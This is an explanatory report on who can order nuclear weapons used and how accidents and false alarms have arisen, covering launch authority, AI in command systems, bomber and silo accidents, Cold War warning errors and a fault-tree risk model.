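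A permissive action link is a lock that keeps a weapon from working until someone enters the right code. The United States began fitting them in the 1960s, though its submarines had no equivalent until about 1997. Russia, France and Pakistan are also known to use them. The locks protect against thieves and rogue officers but not against a bad order from the country's leaders, because the order includes the codes.

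China has long relied on a simpler safeguard, keeping warheads away from missiles. Gregory Kulacki, a China specialist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, says that the missiles and warheads are under different commands, each of which needs its own order. This separation may be weakening. Kristensen and Korda estimate that China had up to 34 warheads deployed with its forces in January 2026, some perhaps on a submarine at sea, where missiles are useful only if they already carry their warheads. China is also developing an early-warning system, which would make launch on warning possible.

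### Commanders who could decide for themselves

Some governments have given commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons, a practice known as pre-delegation. From 1957 to 1968, senior American commanders could use nuclear weapons if an attack left no time for a presidential decision or cut them off from the president. Between 1965 and the end of the Cold War, the joint American and Canadian air defence command could fire low-yield defensive weapons over its own territory, but only under strict conditions and after repeated attempts to reach civilian leaders. In Britain, the air force's Strike Command could retaliate if it could not reach the prime minister or any deputy.

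Fewer states had nuclear weapons in the early Cold War, but more people could have started a nuclear war than the formal rules suggested. Pre-delegation of launch authority could return in a crisis. Pakistan's 2010 law allows the prime minister to delegate powers to military officials, who can delegate them further, and North Korea's constitution now gives Kim Jong Un a similar option.

### Host countries

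The United States keeps nuclear bombs at air bases in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Türkiye. Under NATO's nuclear-sharing arrangements, allied pilots would drop some of them in a war, but only after an order from the American president. A host government could refuse to let its aircraft fly, which gives it a partial veto.

Britain plans to join these arrangements by buying 12 F-35A aircraft, which will give the Royal Air Force a nuclear role from the early 2030s, its first since 1998. The prime minister can order a launch from Britain's submarines, but would need American approval to use the American bombs these aircraft would carry.

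Russia has been building facilities for nuclear weapons in Belarus. It has also deployed the Oreshnik there, a missile that can carry nuclear or conventional warheads. President Vladimir Putin said in 2023 that Russia would keep control of any nuclear weapons it placed in Belarus. Hosting therefore puts nuclear weapons in more countries without adding to the nine that can decide to use them.

### The argument over sole authority

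Sole authority in the United States began as a restraint. On 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, President Harry Truman ordered that no more atomic bombs be dropped without his explicit approval. A 1948 policy document formalized the president's control. One argument for sole authority is still that an elected civilian, rather than a general, should make the decision.

The other main arguments are about speed and deterrence. If several people had to agree, an enemy might expect them to hesitate, or hope to block retaliation by killing one of them. Lewis and Tertrais reply that there is little evidence that adversaries find the threats of "parliamentary" states less credible.

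Critics answer the argument about speed by asking when a president would need to launch quickly. The Union of Concerned Scientists can find only one case, a massive Russian attack meant to disarm the United States, and thinks even that attack could not succeed because most American warheads are on submarines. In 2017 it also described China's arsenal as small, which is less true today. A harder problem is that an attack could leave the submarines intact but destroy the command system that sends them orders. That is a reason to protect communications and the president's successors, but not to let one person start a nuclear war when nobody has attacked.

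Launching quickly is also risky because a warning may be false. The United States and the Soviet Union each had several false warnings during the Cold War, the most famous being the Soviet one in 1983. In the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, Blair says the American system in theory allows enough time to assess an attack and respond, but warns that its speed could let a president rush commanders into a first strike without apparent cause. Even *Should Presidential Command Over Nuclear Launch Have Limitations?*, which argues against limits, acknowledges that few rules exist to establish whether a nuclear attack is justified.

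Most proposed reforms therefore restrict first use but not retaliation. A bill from Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu would require congressional authorisation for any first strike. They argue in the *Letter to Biden on Sole Authority*, from Markey's office, that the Constitution already requires this because only Congress can declare war. Representative Scott Peters, in *Nuclear war shouldn't come down to just one person*, proposes requiring the defense secretary to certify that a first-strike order is valid and legal, with an exception for launch on warning.

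Peters's check would be quicker than a vote in Congress but weaker, because the president chooses the defense secretary and can dismiss one who refuses. The law-journal article *Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* proposes requiring the agreement of the vice president as well, whom the president cannot dismiss. The Union of Concerned Scientists suggests giving this role to officials in the line of succession, because a federal agency already tracks their locations at all times.

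None of these proposals is close to becoming law. In *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, Erin Dumbacher, a nuclear security specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, cites a poll in which 61 per cent of Americans were uncomfortable with sole authority, but notes that few members of Congress have backed the bills. Allies under the American nuclear umbrella are another obstacle, because they want the United States to remain willing to use nuclear weapons in response to an extremely damaging non-nuclear attack on them. Dumbacher also describes a "decide under attack" proposal, which would let the president order retaliation at once but delay its execution until a set hour. She doubts that the military would adopt it.

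### Artificial intelligence in command systems

Kristensen and Korda report that many nuclear command and communication systems now use AI, though secrecy makes it hard to know how much. AI is generally assumed to have supporting roles, such as predicting when equipment will need maintenance, running training simulators and doing routine monitoring, and to have no part in launch authority, targeting or advice during a crisis.

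In November 2024, President Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Dumbacher, who worked on the commitment while in government, says American policy also rules out giving that decision to a machine. According to the Council for a Livable World, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in 2023 would forbid launches by autonomous AI.

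These commitments cover the final decision but not the information behind it. Dumbacher thinks that AI is most likely to enter American systems through planning, intelligence and early warning, and that the main danger is inaccurate information reaching the people in command. A president with ten minutes to decide would have little chance to catch a machine's mistake. Training a model for early warning is also hard, because good data are scarce and no country has faced a nuclear missile attack.

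## Accidents with nuclear weapons in storage, transport and flight

A nuclear weapon can harm people without anyone deciding to use it. It contains high explosive and often sits close to tonnes of aircraft or rocket fuel, and crews have to move, guard and service it for decades. Accidents with American weapons have never caused a nuclear explosion, but they have killed aircrew and rescuers, scattered plutonium in Spain and Greenland, and left bombs on the seabed.

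### What has to fail

A modern fission bomb works only if the high explosive around its core squeezes the core evenly from all sides. The detonators have to fire within a microsecond of each other, and early bombs had 32 of them. For an accident to set off a full nuclear explosion, the weapon's electrical system would have to charge up and fire all the detonators together, as it would in an attack. Weapons have switches, timers and sensors to prevent this.

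Much less has to go wrong for an accident to scatter plutonium than to cause a nuclear explosion. If the weapon's conventional explosive burns, or detonates at a single point, it can spread the core as a fine dust that is dangerous to inhale. A weapon can also be lost without malfunctioning, because a crew in trouble may drop it to keep the plane flying. Atomic Archive's *Broken Arrows* counts six American weapons that were never recovered.

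Before the late 1950s, American crews usually kept the core separate from the bomb until shortly before use, so a crash could not cause a nuclear explosion. The "sealed-pit" weapons that followed have the core permanently inside the explosive, which made them quicker to use but meant that any accident with one involved a complete bomb. Sandia, the American laboratory responsible for the weapons' safety devices, concluded in 1959 that safety was "fundamentally a matter of playing percentages", according to the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014).

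### Three bomber crashes

In the 1960s, the United States kept some B-52 bombers in the air around the clock with hydrogen bombs on board, so that a surprise attack could not destroy them all on the ground. On 24 January 1961, one of these planes broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two Mark 39 bombs fell out. Each had a yield of roughly 4 megatons, about 260 times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

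As the plane broke up, the forces pulled out the safety pins on one bomb and started its generator. Its parachute opened and its batteries came on, as they would in a deliberate drop. The bomb did not explode because its arming switch was still set to "safe". The other bomb's parachute failed, so its high-voltage battery never started. The impact with the ground turned its switch to "armed" but also broke the electrical contacts. Part of that bomb, containing uranium, is still buried in the field.

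In a 1969 memo, the Sandia engineer Parker Jones wrote that "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had prevented a catastrophe. The switch worked as intended, but it was a poor last defence. Weaver explains in *One in a Million, Given the Accident* that bombers had flown with the same kind of switch in the armed position because of short circuits or crew mistakes.

On 17 January 1966, a B-52 collided with its refuelling tanker above Palomares, a village in southern Spain, and seven of the eleven crew died. The bomber carried four hydrogen bombs. The high explosive in two of them went off on impact and spread plutonium over the area, but did not squeeze the cores evenly enough for a nuclear explosion. Searchers found the third bomb on land and took until April to recover the fourth from the sea. These figures come from the Department of Defense's *Narrative Summaries of Accidents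 Involving U.S. Nuclear Weapons 1950-1980*, but the National Security Archive's account says three bombs exploded.

American teams shipped about 1,400 tons of soil and vegetation to the United States, but much of the plutonium stayed. Actualidad Almanzora's *Tercer recurso de los ecologistas ante la Audiencia Nacional* (2026) reports that campaigners are going to court over 41 hectares still contaminated. Actualidad Almanzora reported in November 2026 that, in a related case, Spain's National Court would not decide for another year whether to order a clean-up. It also reports that the United States is considering paying $150,000 each to 350 veterans who were sent to the site.

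On 21 January 1968, two years after Palomares, another B-52 crashed on the sea ice near the American air base at Thule, Greenland. One of the seven crew died. The crash and fire destroyed all four hydrogen bombs and scattered plutonium, again without a nuclear explosion. Crews spent four months removing about 6,700 cubic metres of contaminated ice, snow, water and debris. One uranium part, about the size of a ceremonial baton, remains missing. The Air Force ended its airborne alert flights the day after the crash. The Department of Defense also attributes that decision to their cost and to the arrival of long-range missiles, which had made the flights less necessary.

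### A silo, a wrong cargo and a test range

Land-based missiles brought different dangers, including fuel explosions. In September 1980, a repairman in a silo near Damascus, Arkansas, dropped a heavy socket from a wrench. It fell about 20 metres, bounced and punctured a fuel tank on a Titan II missile. More than eight hours later, the fuel vapour exploded, killing one airman and injuring 21. The blast threw the 9-megaton warhead out of the silo, but the warhead landed intact because its explosive did not go off and no firing signal reached the detonators.

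On 29 August 2007, crews at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded a B-52 with cruise missiles that were supposed to have no nuclear warheads, but six still had them. The plane stood overnight without the guards that nuclear weapons require and then flew to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana, where the missiles sat unguarded for hours more before anyone noticed. The warheads were undamaged and unarmed. Several people who should have checked the missiles did not, and one officer inspected only those under the wing that carried no nuclear warheads. The incident contributed to the removal of the Air Force's top civilian and military leaders in 2008.

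Russia's best-known recent accident probably did not involve a warhead. On 8 August 2019, an explosion at a naval test range near Nyonoksa, on the White Sea, killed at least five Rosatom employees. Russian officials said they had been testing a liquid-fuelled engine with an "isotope power source". American officials concluded that the team had been recovering a Burevestnik, a reactor-powered cruise missile, from the seabed, and that a nuclear reaction had caused the blast. Russia's weather agency later reported short-lived isotopes of barium and strontium, which fission produces, so they fit the American explanation better. Radiation in the nearby city of Severodvinsk rose to as much as 16 times its normal level, then fell back within hours.

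### How many accidents

The United States officially counts 32 serious nuclear weapons accidents, known in military slang as "Broken Arrows", between 1950 and 1980, and none since. The definition covers events such as an unauthorised launch, the burning or explosion of a weapon, contamination, or the loss of a weapon, and does not include the Minot flight.

The official count of accidents depends heavily on what officials chose to include. Maggelet and Oskins (2014) point out in *How Many Broken Arrows?* that the count stood at 17 in 1968, and that the final version still omits four failed launches of nuclear-armed Thor missiles in the Pacific in 1962. The journalist Eric Schlosser calls the figure of 32 "completely arbitrary" in *Interview with Eric Schlosser* (Drollette, 2023). He says that 16 of the 32 accidents could not have led to a nuclear explosion, while the list leaves out a January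 1961 fire at Lakenheath, England, that engulfed a hydrogen bomb under a fighter plane.

Schlosser also obtained a military document listing about 1,000 accidents and incidents between 1957 and 1967, many of them trivial. His book *Command and Control* (2013) cites a study for Sandia that found at least 1,200 weapons were involved in "significant" incidents or accidents between 1950 and March 1968.

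Nobody outside the governments of the other eight nuclear-armed states can give a reliable total of their accidents, but some cases are known. A Soviet submarine, K-219, sank in the Atlantic in 1986 with roughly 30 warheads. In 1987, a British lorry carrying two nuclear bombs slid off an icy road in Wiltshire and overturned. A British and a French missile submarine collided in 2009. India accidentally fired a conventional missile into Pakistan in March 2022. Much less is known about China, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea, including whether their warheads would survive a fire or a fall as well as American ones. We can therefore infer almost nothing from a lack of reported accidents in these countries about how many they have had.

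### The 1968 safety standards

After Palomares and Thule, the Pentagon replaced a confusing set of targets with common limits on the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion. Carl Walske, the defense secretary's assistant for atomic energy, issued them in March 1968:

- In normal storage and operation, the chance must be no more than one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime.
- In an accident, such as a crash or fire, it must be no more than one in a million for each weapon exposed.

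Both limits apply before the weapon receives its "pre-arm" signal, an early step in preparing it for use.

Walske also required weapons to be "one-point safe". If the high explosive goes off at a single point, as it might in a crash, the chance of a nuclear explosion must be less than one in a million. A nuclear explosion here usually means any nuclear energy release greater than that of 4 pounds of TNT. Designers meet this requirement by ensuring that an explosion starting on one side deforms the core without compressing it enough for a significant chain reaction. The explosion can still scatter plutonium, as it did at Palomares.

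Engineers cannot test enough weapons to confirm odds of one in a million, so Sandia redesigned weapons to make their behaviour in an accident easier to predict. A barrier keeps stray electricity away from the detonators. A switch called a strong link lets current through only if it receives a complex signal that an accident is very unlikely to produce. A weak link is an essential part that fails early in a fire, so the weapon stops working before the heat can destroy the barrier. If two safety systems fail independently, each once in a thousand accidents, both should fail in one accident in a million.

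### What the limits mean for an arsenal

A country that keeps an arsenal of 5,000 weapons for 60 years, replacing each weapon after 30, goes through 10,000 weapon lifetimes. For very small risks, the total chance of an explosion is roughly the number of weapons exposed multiplied by the chance for each. The table also includes two possible accident rates. The lower is the official American rate of about one accident a year, assuming two weapons in each accident. The higher counts all 1,200 weapons in the Sandia study as if they had been in a crash or fire.

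| Situation | Weapons exposed in 60 years | Limit for each | Total chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal storage and operation | 10,000 lifetimes | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100,000 |
| Accidents at the official rate | 120 | 1 in a million | About 1 in 8,000 |
| Accidents at the rate in the Sandia study | About 4,000 | 1 in a million | About 1 in 250 |

Most of the risk comes from accidents. The total depends on how many occur, and the standards do not limit that number. The highest figure is deliberately pessimistic, because many of the incidents it is based on were mild and the American arsenal was then much larger than 5,000 weapons.

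The National Security Archive describes the 1968 limit differently, as one in a million a year for an arsenal of at least 10,000 weapons. The two versions roughly agree if a weapon lasts ten years and the arsenal has about one accident a year.

These calculations also assume that every weapon meets the standards, which was not true for decades. In the mid-1970s, Sandia's experts could not work out how unsafe some of the weapons were. They named four weapons that needed urgent attention, including the B53, the bomb version of the warhead in the Damascus accident. When they showed defense officials a board of burned and crushed weapon parts, some of the officials reacted angrily, according to the National Security Archive (2022). Weaver says that only half the American stockpile had the new safety design in 1990.

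The standards do not cover a deliberate launch, theft, or an accident that leaders mistake for an attack, although the 1959 Sandia study had already raised that last danger. They also set no limit on how often an accident may scatter plutonium.

### Sagan and the high-reliability reply

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan argues that organisations handling nuclear weapons cannot avoid serious accidents indefinitely. He builds on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", according to which some systems are so complex that their failures combine in ways nobody foresees. If such a system is also "tightly coupled", one failure leads to the next before anyone can intervene. In a summary also called *Limits of safety*, Sagan adds that backup devices can share a hidden weakness, and that people protecting their own interests learn too little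 from near-accidents. He expects states with new nuclear forces to face even greater risks.

Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, had reached more hopeful conclusions from studying aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They found that some organisations run dangerous technology with very few accidents because their leaders put safety first, train staff constantly, build in backups and learn from mistakes. On this view, the absence of an accidental nuclear explosion is an achievement. Schlosser credits it partly to skilled engineers and military discipline, and partly to luck.

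Several of the accidents support Sagan's point about backups. At Goldsboro, the break-up of the plane defeated several safety devices on the same bomb. At Minot, several people skipped checks that should have caught one another's mistakes. If one accident in 10,000 disabled two safety systems together, the chance of failure would be at least a hundred times the one-in-a-million limit, however reliable each system was on its own.

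The Thule crash is one of Sagan's most telling examples. The bomber was there partly so its crew could report whether the base's early-warning radar had been attacked if the radar went silent. A nuclear explosion in the crash could have destroyed both the radar and the plane, and commanders might have mistaken the loss of contact for a Soviet attack.

Damascus fits the theory less well. The crew had more than eight hours between the leak and the explosion, so it had time to respond, but it had no safe way to stop the leak. The warhead survived the explosion. The United States also learned from its accidents, as the high-reliability view predicts, but slowly and sometimes only under outside pressure. In 1990, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney banned one type of nuclear missile from bombers on alert after members of Congress and the press had taken up safety warnings from the laboratories.

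The lack of a nuclear explosion cannot settle the dispute. If 16 accidents could have caused one and none did, the true chance in each could still have been as high as 17 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. Even if all 1,200 weapons in the Sandia study are counted, the upper limit is about 1 in 400. Confirming the one-in-a-million standard this way would take about three million accidents without an explosion. The record supports Sagan's claim that accidents keep happening and that backups can fail together, but it does not show that a nuclear explosion is inevitable.

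Some critics think accidental explosions get too much attention. The Los Alamos Study Group's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* argued in 1995 that warhead upgrades saved far fewer lives per dollar than other federal safety spending. That may be right for warheads that already had modern safety features. But the group also wrote that, apart from possible harm to clean-up crews and people near accident sites, no weapon was known to have injured anyone in an accident. The Department of Defense's list contradicts this with a March 1958 accident in which a bomber dropped a bomb without its core near Florence, South Carolina, and the high explosive injured several people on the ground.

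### Why accidents became rarer

Of the 32 accidents on the official list, all but Damascus happened by the spring of 1968. The American arsenal shrank from about 31,000 weapons in 1967 to about 24,000 in 1980, far too little to explain the drop in accidents. Aircraft were involved in 27 of the 32, so the end of airborne alert and the shift to missiles probably mattered more.

An early military study also found that the risk of an accidental explosion depended heavily on how weapons were handled. Weaver reports that it put the chance at one in 10 million over the lifetime of a weapon in storage, but estimated a one-in-five chance each decade that one of the hydrogen bombs loaded on planes would go off. The second estimate was probably too high, but the contrast explains why an arsenal's size is a poor guide to its danger, since a thousand warheads in a bunker may be safer than a few dozen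 on aircraft.

The spread of civilian nuclear technology had no visible effect on accidents with nuclear weapons. The number of power reactors worldwide roughly tripled in the 1970s, the decade for which the official list has no accidents. None of the accidents whose details are public began at a power station or a hospital, and closing every civilian reactor would not have made the bombs over Goldsboro safer. China, by contrast, could increase its risk of an accident without building another warhead by moving more of its existing ones from storage onto missiles.

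## False alarms and the risk of launch by mistake

Leaders could also start a nuclear war by mistake if they believed a false warning and retaliated for an attack that never happened. Specialists call this inadvertent war. For it to happen, a series of people must all fail to recognise the false alarm in time.

### From the sensor to the order

The United States watches for missiles with two kinds of sensor. Satellites detect the heat of a rocket engine soon after launch, and ground radars pick up the missile itself some minutes later. One fault is unlikely to affect both, so operators use each to check the other. The data go to NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that assesses warnings, and to other command posts. The US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, describe three levels of conference call that can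 follow:

- In a missile display conference, duty officers at the command posts compare their data.
- A threat assessment conference brings in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and starts steps to protect the forces.
- A missile attack conference brings in the president, who can then order a launch.

Nearly all alarms end at the first level. In 1979, officers held 1,544 routine display conferences and another 78 about possible threats to North America. They held four threat assessment conferences between the start of 1979 and the middle of 1980. The United States is not known to have held a missile attack conference.

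A missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive if launched from land and 15 or less if launched from a submarine, and detecting the attack and sending out orders use up part of that time. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) uses the following estimates of the minutes left for a decision, taken from a 1986 study. Each cell gives a best guess and a range.

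| Apparent attack | If one kind of sensor is enough | If both kinds must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles at the United States | 20 (15–25.5) | 15 (8–22.5) |
| Submarine missiles at the United States | 3 (0–5.5) | 0 (0–2.5) |
| Land-based missiles at Russia | 16 (9–23) | 11 (2–20) |
| Submarine missiles at Russia | 0 (0–1) | 0 (0–1) |

Some analysts estimate that the president would have ten minutes or less to decide how to respond to a missile attack. For land-based missiles aimed at the United States, the best guesses are longer than that. For submarine missiles, they are much shorter. Waiting for a second kind of sensor to confirm the warning rules out more false alarms but takes about five minutes, which leaders would not have if the missile came from a nearby submarine.

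On 3 October 1979, a radar in Oregon misidentified a falling rocket body as a submarine-launched missile. The Pentagon called Colonel William Odom, military assistant to President Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, at four in the morning. Odom later said the call made him wonder "how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

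### The American alarms of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, showed a massive Soviet attack. Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard. Software for testing the computers with a simulated attack had somehow reached the live displays, and NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the failure. The usual explanation is that a technician loaded a training tape by mistake, but the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion.

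Officers cancelled the alert because the satellites and radars showed no attack, as PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* explains. Staff also doubted the warning from the start because relations with Moscow were calm, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*.

According to a well-known story in the memoirs of Robert Gates, who later became defense secretary, Odom woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at 3 a.m. to report 250 Soviet missiles, and then 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling the president when Odom rang again to say it was a false alarm. The National Security Archive dated the story to 9 November, but PBS says the alarm that day came shortly before 9 a.m. The call fits better with the alarm of 3 June 1980, which began at about 2:25 a.m. in Washington.

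A computer chip worth less than 50 cents caused the June 1980 false alarms. NORAD checked its lines to other command posts by constantly sending them a message in the format of a real attack report, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos. According to Pavel Podvig's *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), Strategic Air Command saw two submarine-launched missiles on its display, and 18 seconds later it saw 200. Within about two minutes, it had ordered bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The Pentagon's display later showed 220 land-based missiles that had supposedly already landed.

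The sensors detected no missiles, and the displays at the command posts showed different numbers. Officers concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. Even so, 24 minutes into the alarm, the Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference, and an airborne command post took off in the Pacific. The alert lasted 33 minutes. Three days later, NORAD ran the same equipment in the same way to find the fault. The false missiles appeared again, and Strategic Air Command sent its crews back to their aircraft.

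NORAD then changed the test message so that it no longer resembled an attack report. Its staff had been unable to see what it was sending to the other command posts, so it also installed a screen that displayed those messages.

### Petrov and the Soviet satellites

On the night of 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites reported the launch of one American missile and then several more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the satellite command centre, told his superiors that the alarm was false. He could see no launch in the satellite images, did not expect the United States to attack with so few missiles, and knew that the system, which had formally entered service only nine months earlier, was unreliable. Investigators found that its software had misread the signal in difficult lighting.

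Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, thinks that the many accounts crediting Petrov with preventing a nuclear war exaggerate the danger. The computer had probably already sent the alarm to the General Staff, where several other people could have rejected it. If they had believed it, the Soviet leaders' next step would have been a "preliminary command", which connects the channels for a launch order but launches nothing. The General Staff would then have waited for confirmation, normally from nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.

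The Soviet Union had other false alarms. In January 1978, the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran a training programme that simulated a missile attack from China, to impress a visiting party official. The alarm reached the General Staff, and officers cancelled the alert about seven minutes before the simulated missiles were due to land. In the mid-1970s, a malfunction sent about thirty missile command centres an order to go on alert. Only one did so, because staff at the others recognised the order as a mistake.

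### The Norwegian rocket

On 25 January 1995, scientists launched a large rocket from northern Norway to study the upper atmosphere. A Russian early-warning radar detected it and apparently raised an alarm. Norway had announced the launch, but the notice probably never reached the radar's operators.

President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his Cheget, the communications case for nuclear orders, during the incident. If he did, this is the only known case of a Russian or American leader considering a nuclear launch because of a false warning. Podvig doubts that he did, because he knows of no disinterested source who confirms that anyone activated the cases that day. There is also some evidence that officials demonstrated one to Yeltsin the day after. Nobody has reported that Yeltsin issued the preliminary command. An alarm did occur, but the evidence that Yeltsin came within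 minutes of launching is weak.

### Weapons in local hands

During the Cuban missile crisis, the danger on the Soviet submarine B-59 came from a local commander under pressure. On 27 October 1962, American ships and aircraft were trying to force it to surface near Cuba. The submarine carried a nuclear torpedo, its crew was suffering from extreme heat, and its captain, Valentin Savitsky, could not easily contact Moscow.

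Witnesses disagree about what happened next. Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, said Savitsky ordered the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo and that Vasily Arkhipov, a more senior officer, helped calm him. Peace News, a pacifist newspaper, says that two other Soviet officers also remembered the order, and that Savitsky changed his mind while the submarine was still submerged.

Arkhipov described a different danger at a conference in 1997. After B-59 surfaced, an American plane blinded the men on the bridge with searchlights. Arkhipov said Savitsky could have instinctively dived without considering whether the plane was firing at the submarine or around it. The National Security Archive reads this as implicit confirmation that Savitsky could have used the torpedo that night, though Arkhipov played down both his own part and how close Savitsky came to using it. The accounts support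 the view that the risk was serious, but not the popular story that one man saved the world in a formal vote.

In March 2022, an Indian air force crew accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile during maintenance, when there was no crisis and no warning of an attack. The missile flew about 120 kilometres into Pakistan and landed without killing anyone. India at first blamed a technical malfunction and later dismissed three officers for breaking procedures. Pakistan's air force tracked the missile but had only a few minutes to work out what it was. The two countries' armies have a hotline, but Pakistan complained that India had not told it at once, and India took two days to admit the launch in public.

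### A model of the risk

Barrett and colleagues estimated the yearly chance that the United States or Russia would launch because of a false warning. They used a fault tree, which traces a disaster back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Engineers also use this method for nuclear power stations. The model multiplies the probabilities of failures that must all happen, and adds the rates of routes that could each lead to a launch on their own.

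For each kind of false alarm, the model takes the number expected in a year (*r*), the chance that it reaches the leaders as an apparent attack (*a*) and the chance that they then launch (*b*). The probability of at least one mistaken launch in a year is:

P = 1 − e^(−λ), where λ is the sum of *r* × *a* × *b* over all kinds of alarm

Suppose the two countries together have 1.7 threat assessment conferences a year, 2 per cent of these reach the leaders, and the leaders launch in a third of such cases. Then λ is about 0.011, and the yearly risk is about 1.1 per cent. The model repeats this kind of calculation 10,000 times, drawing each input from a range:

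| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Missile display conferences | 43 to 255 a year in each country |
| Threat assessment conferences | None or two a year in each country |
| Chance of a US-Russian crisis | 0 to 6 per cent a year, most likely 2 per cent |
| Length of a crisis | 13 to 30 days |
| Chance that leaders launch in calm times | One-third on average |
| Chance that leaders launch in a crisis | One-half on average |

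For a crisis, the model also includes first-level alarms that officers cannot resolve in time. If officers need *y* minutes on average to resolve an alarm and have *w* minutes to do so, the chance that it is still unresolved when time runs out is e^(−*w*/*y*). With *y* at 3.5 minutes, the chance is about 1 per cent when they have 16 minutes and about 40 per cent when they have just over three.

The estimated chance of a mistaken launch each year averages 2 per cent, with a median of 0.9 per cent and a 90 per cent range of 0.02 to 7 per cent. If leaders would never believe a warning in calm times, the average falls to 1 per cent and the median to 0.3 per cent.

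The model's weakest assumption is the probability that leaders would launch in response to an alarm. For calm times, this is based on one case, the Norwegian rocket. The model starts by treating every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and one alarm without a launch lowers the average from a half to a third. If Podvig is right that the alarm didn't reach Yeltsin in time, there are no cases, and the same method gives an average of a half. Removing one case changes the estimate this much because there is so little evidence behind it.

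Barrett and colleagues also assume that Russian procedures work much like American ones, whereas Podvig describes a Soviet system designed to wait for explosions. The alarm rates in their model come from American data for 1977 to 1983, because NORAD stopped publishing such data. They advise readers to rely on the ranges and trends more than on any single figure, and the model is most useful for comparing remedies.

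### Luck or working safeguards

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war in June 1980, because the people in the system had judged the data correctly. Harold Brown, the defense secretary, told Carter that more false alarms were likely but that "human safeguards" would prevent any irreversible step. The Soviet record gives this view some support, because operators distrusted their equipment and the procedures gave leaders a way to respond without launching.

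Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studied nuclear accidents, is less reassured. He argues that if a false alarm had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a serious political dispute, American officers might have sent up the bombers or done something worse. In Podvig's account of June 1980, officers kept working through their checklists after they had concluded that the data were wrong, which also casts doubt on the human safeguards. Podvig thinks an assessment from a sophisticated AI system could be harder to dismiss than a screen of random numbers, especially if NORAD could not explain how the system had reached it.

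A crisis would weaken several safeguards at once. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, wrote that NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radars and intelligence about Soviet intentions, and that any two were enough for a high-confidence warning. In a crisis, the intelligence would already point to an attack, so a single faulty sensor could be enough to produce that warning. The early-warning alarms described here all happened outside a crisis as severe as the Cuban missile crisis, so they are weak evidence of how the safeguards would perform under those conditions.

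Selection effects can also make it hard to judge the risk from the absence of a nuclear war so far. Imagine a thousand worlds that each have ten serious false alarms. If each alarm has a 1 per cent chance of causing a nuclear war, about 904 worlds will avoid one. If the chance is 10 per cent, about 349 will. Historians in all of these surviving worlds would look back on ten alarms and no war. If a war left no historians, nobody would be able to look back on any other record, so historians could not use theirs to work out how high the risk had been.

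This argument is weaker for nuclear war than for a disaster that kills everyone. A war in 1983 would probably have left survivors in many countries who would know about it. The absence of war is therefore some evidence that the risk was not very high, but Barrett and colleagues calculate that 37 years without an inadvertent war rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only a yearly risk above 8 per cent.

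The safeguards worked in the known cases, and most of those cases were further from war than popular accounts suggest. But the safeguards' success also depended on lucky circumstances, such as calm relations or obviously inconsistent data.

### Taking missiles off alert

The most direct remedy is to make missiles slower to launch, for example by storing the warheads separately. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (2016) argues that high alert raises the risk of a mistaken launch with no appreciable benefit to national security. Opponents reply that each side would struggle to check what the other had done, and that in a crisis both might race to put their missiles back on alert.

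To get round this, Podvig has suggested that each country take its forces off alert part of the time and keep the timing secret, so that an enemy could never choose a safe moment to attack. In the model, the median risk falls from 0.9 to 0.5 per cent a year if both countries keep their forces off alert half the time. Moving missile submarines away from the other country's coasts instead cuts it to 0.3 per cent, because it gives leaders more time. But that would work only if each side believed that the submarines had moved.

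Neither idea has become policy. More than 2,000 warheads were still on high alert in January 2026, and Kristensen and Korda think China and India may have begun to keep some at that level occasionally. Russia's doctrine has also moved towards launch on warning. Since 2020 it has listed reliable data on a ballistic missile launch against Russia as a condition that could lead to nuclear use, and a 2024 revision added mass attacks by aircraft and other weapons. Podvig thinks this wording may be meant partly to keep enemies uncertain.

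### Hotlines, launch notices and reviews

The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after messages had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban crisis. In 1971 they agreed to tell each other about nuclear accidents and unidentified objects on their warning systems, and in 1976 they signed a protocol, apparently secret until 2013, that updated the arrangements. A hotline can help leaders clear up a mistake, but it is of little use unless one side calls and the other answers. India did not call Pakistan on their hotline after accidentally firing a missile into Pakistani territory in 2022, and China's defence minister declined an American call after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

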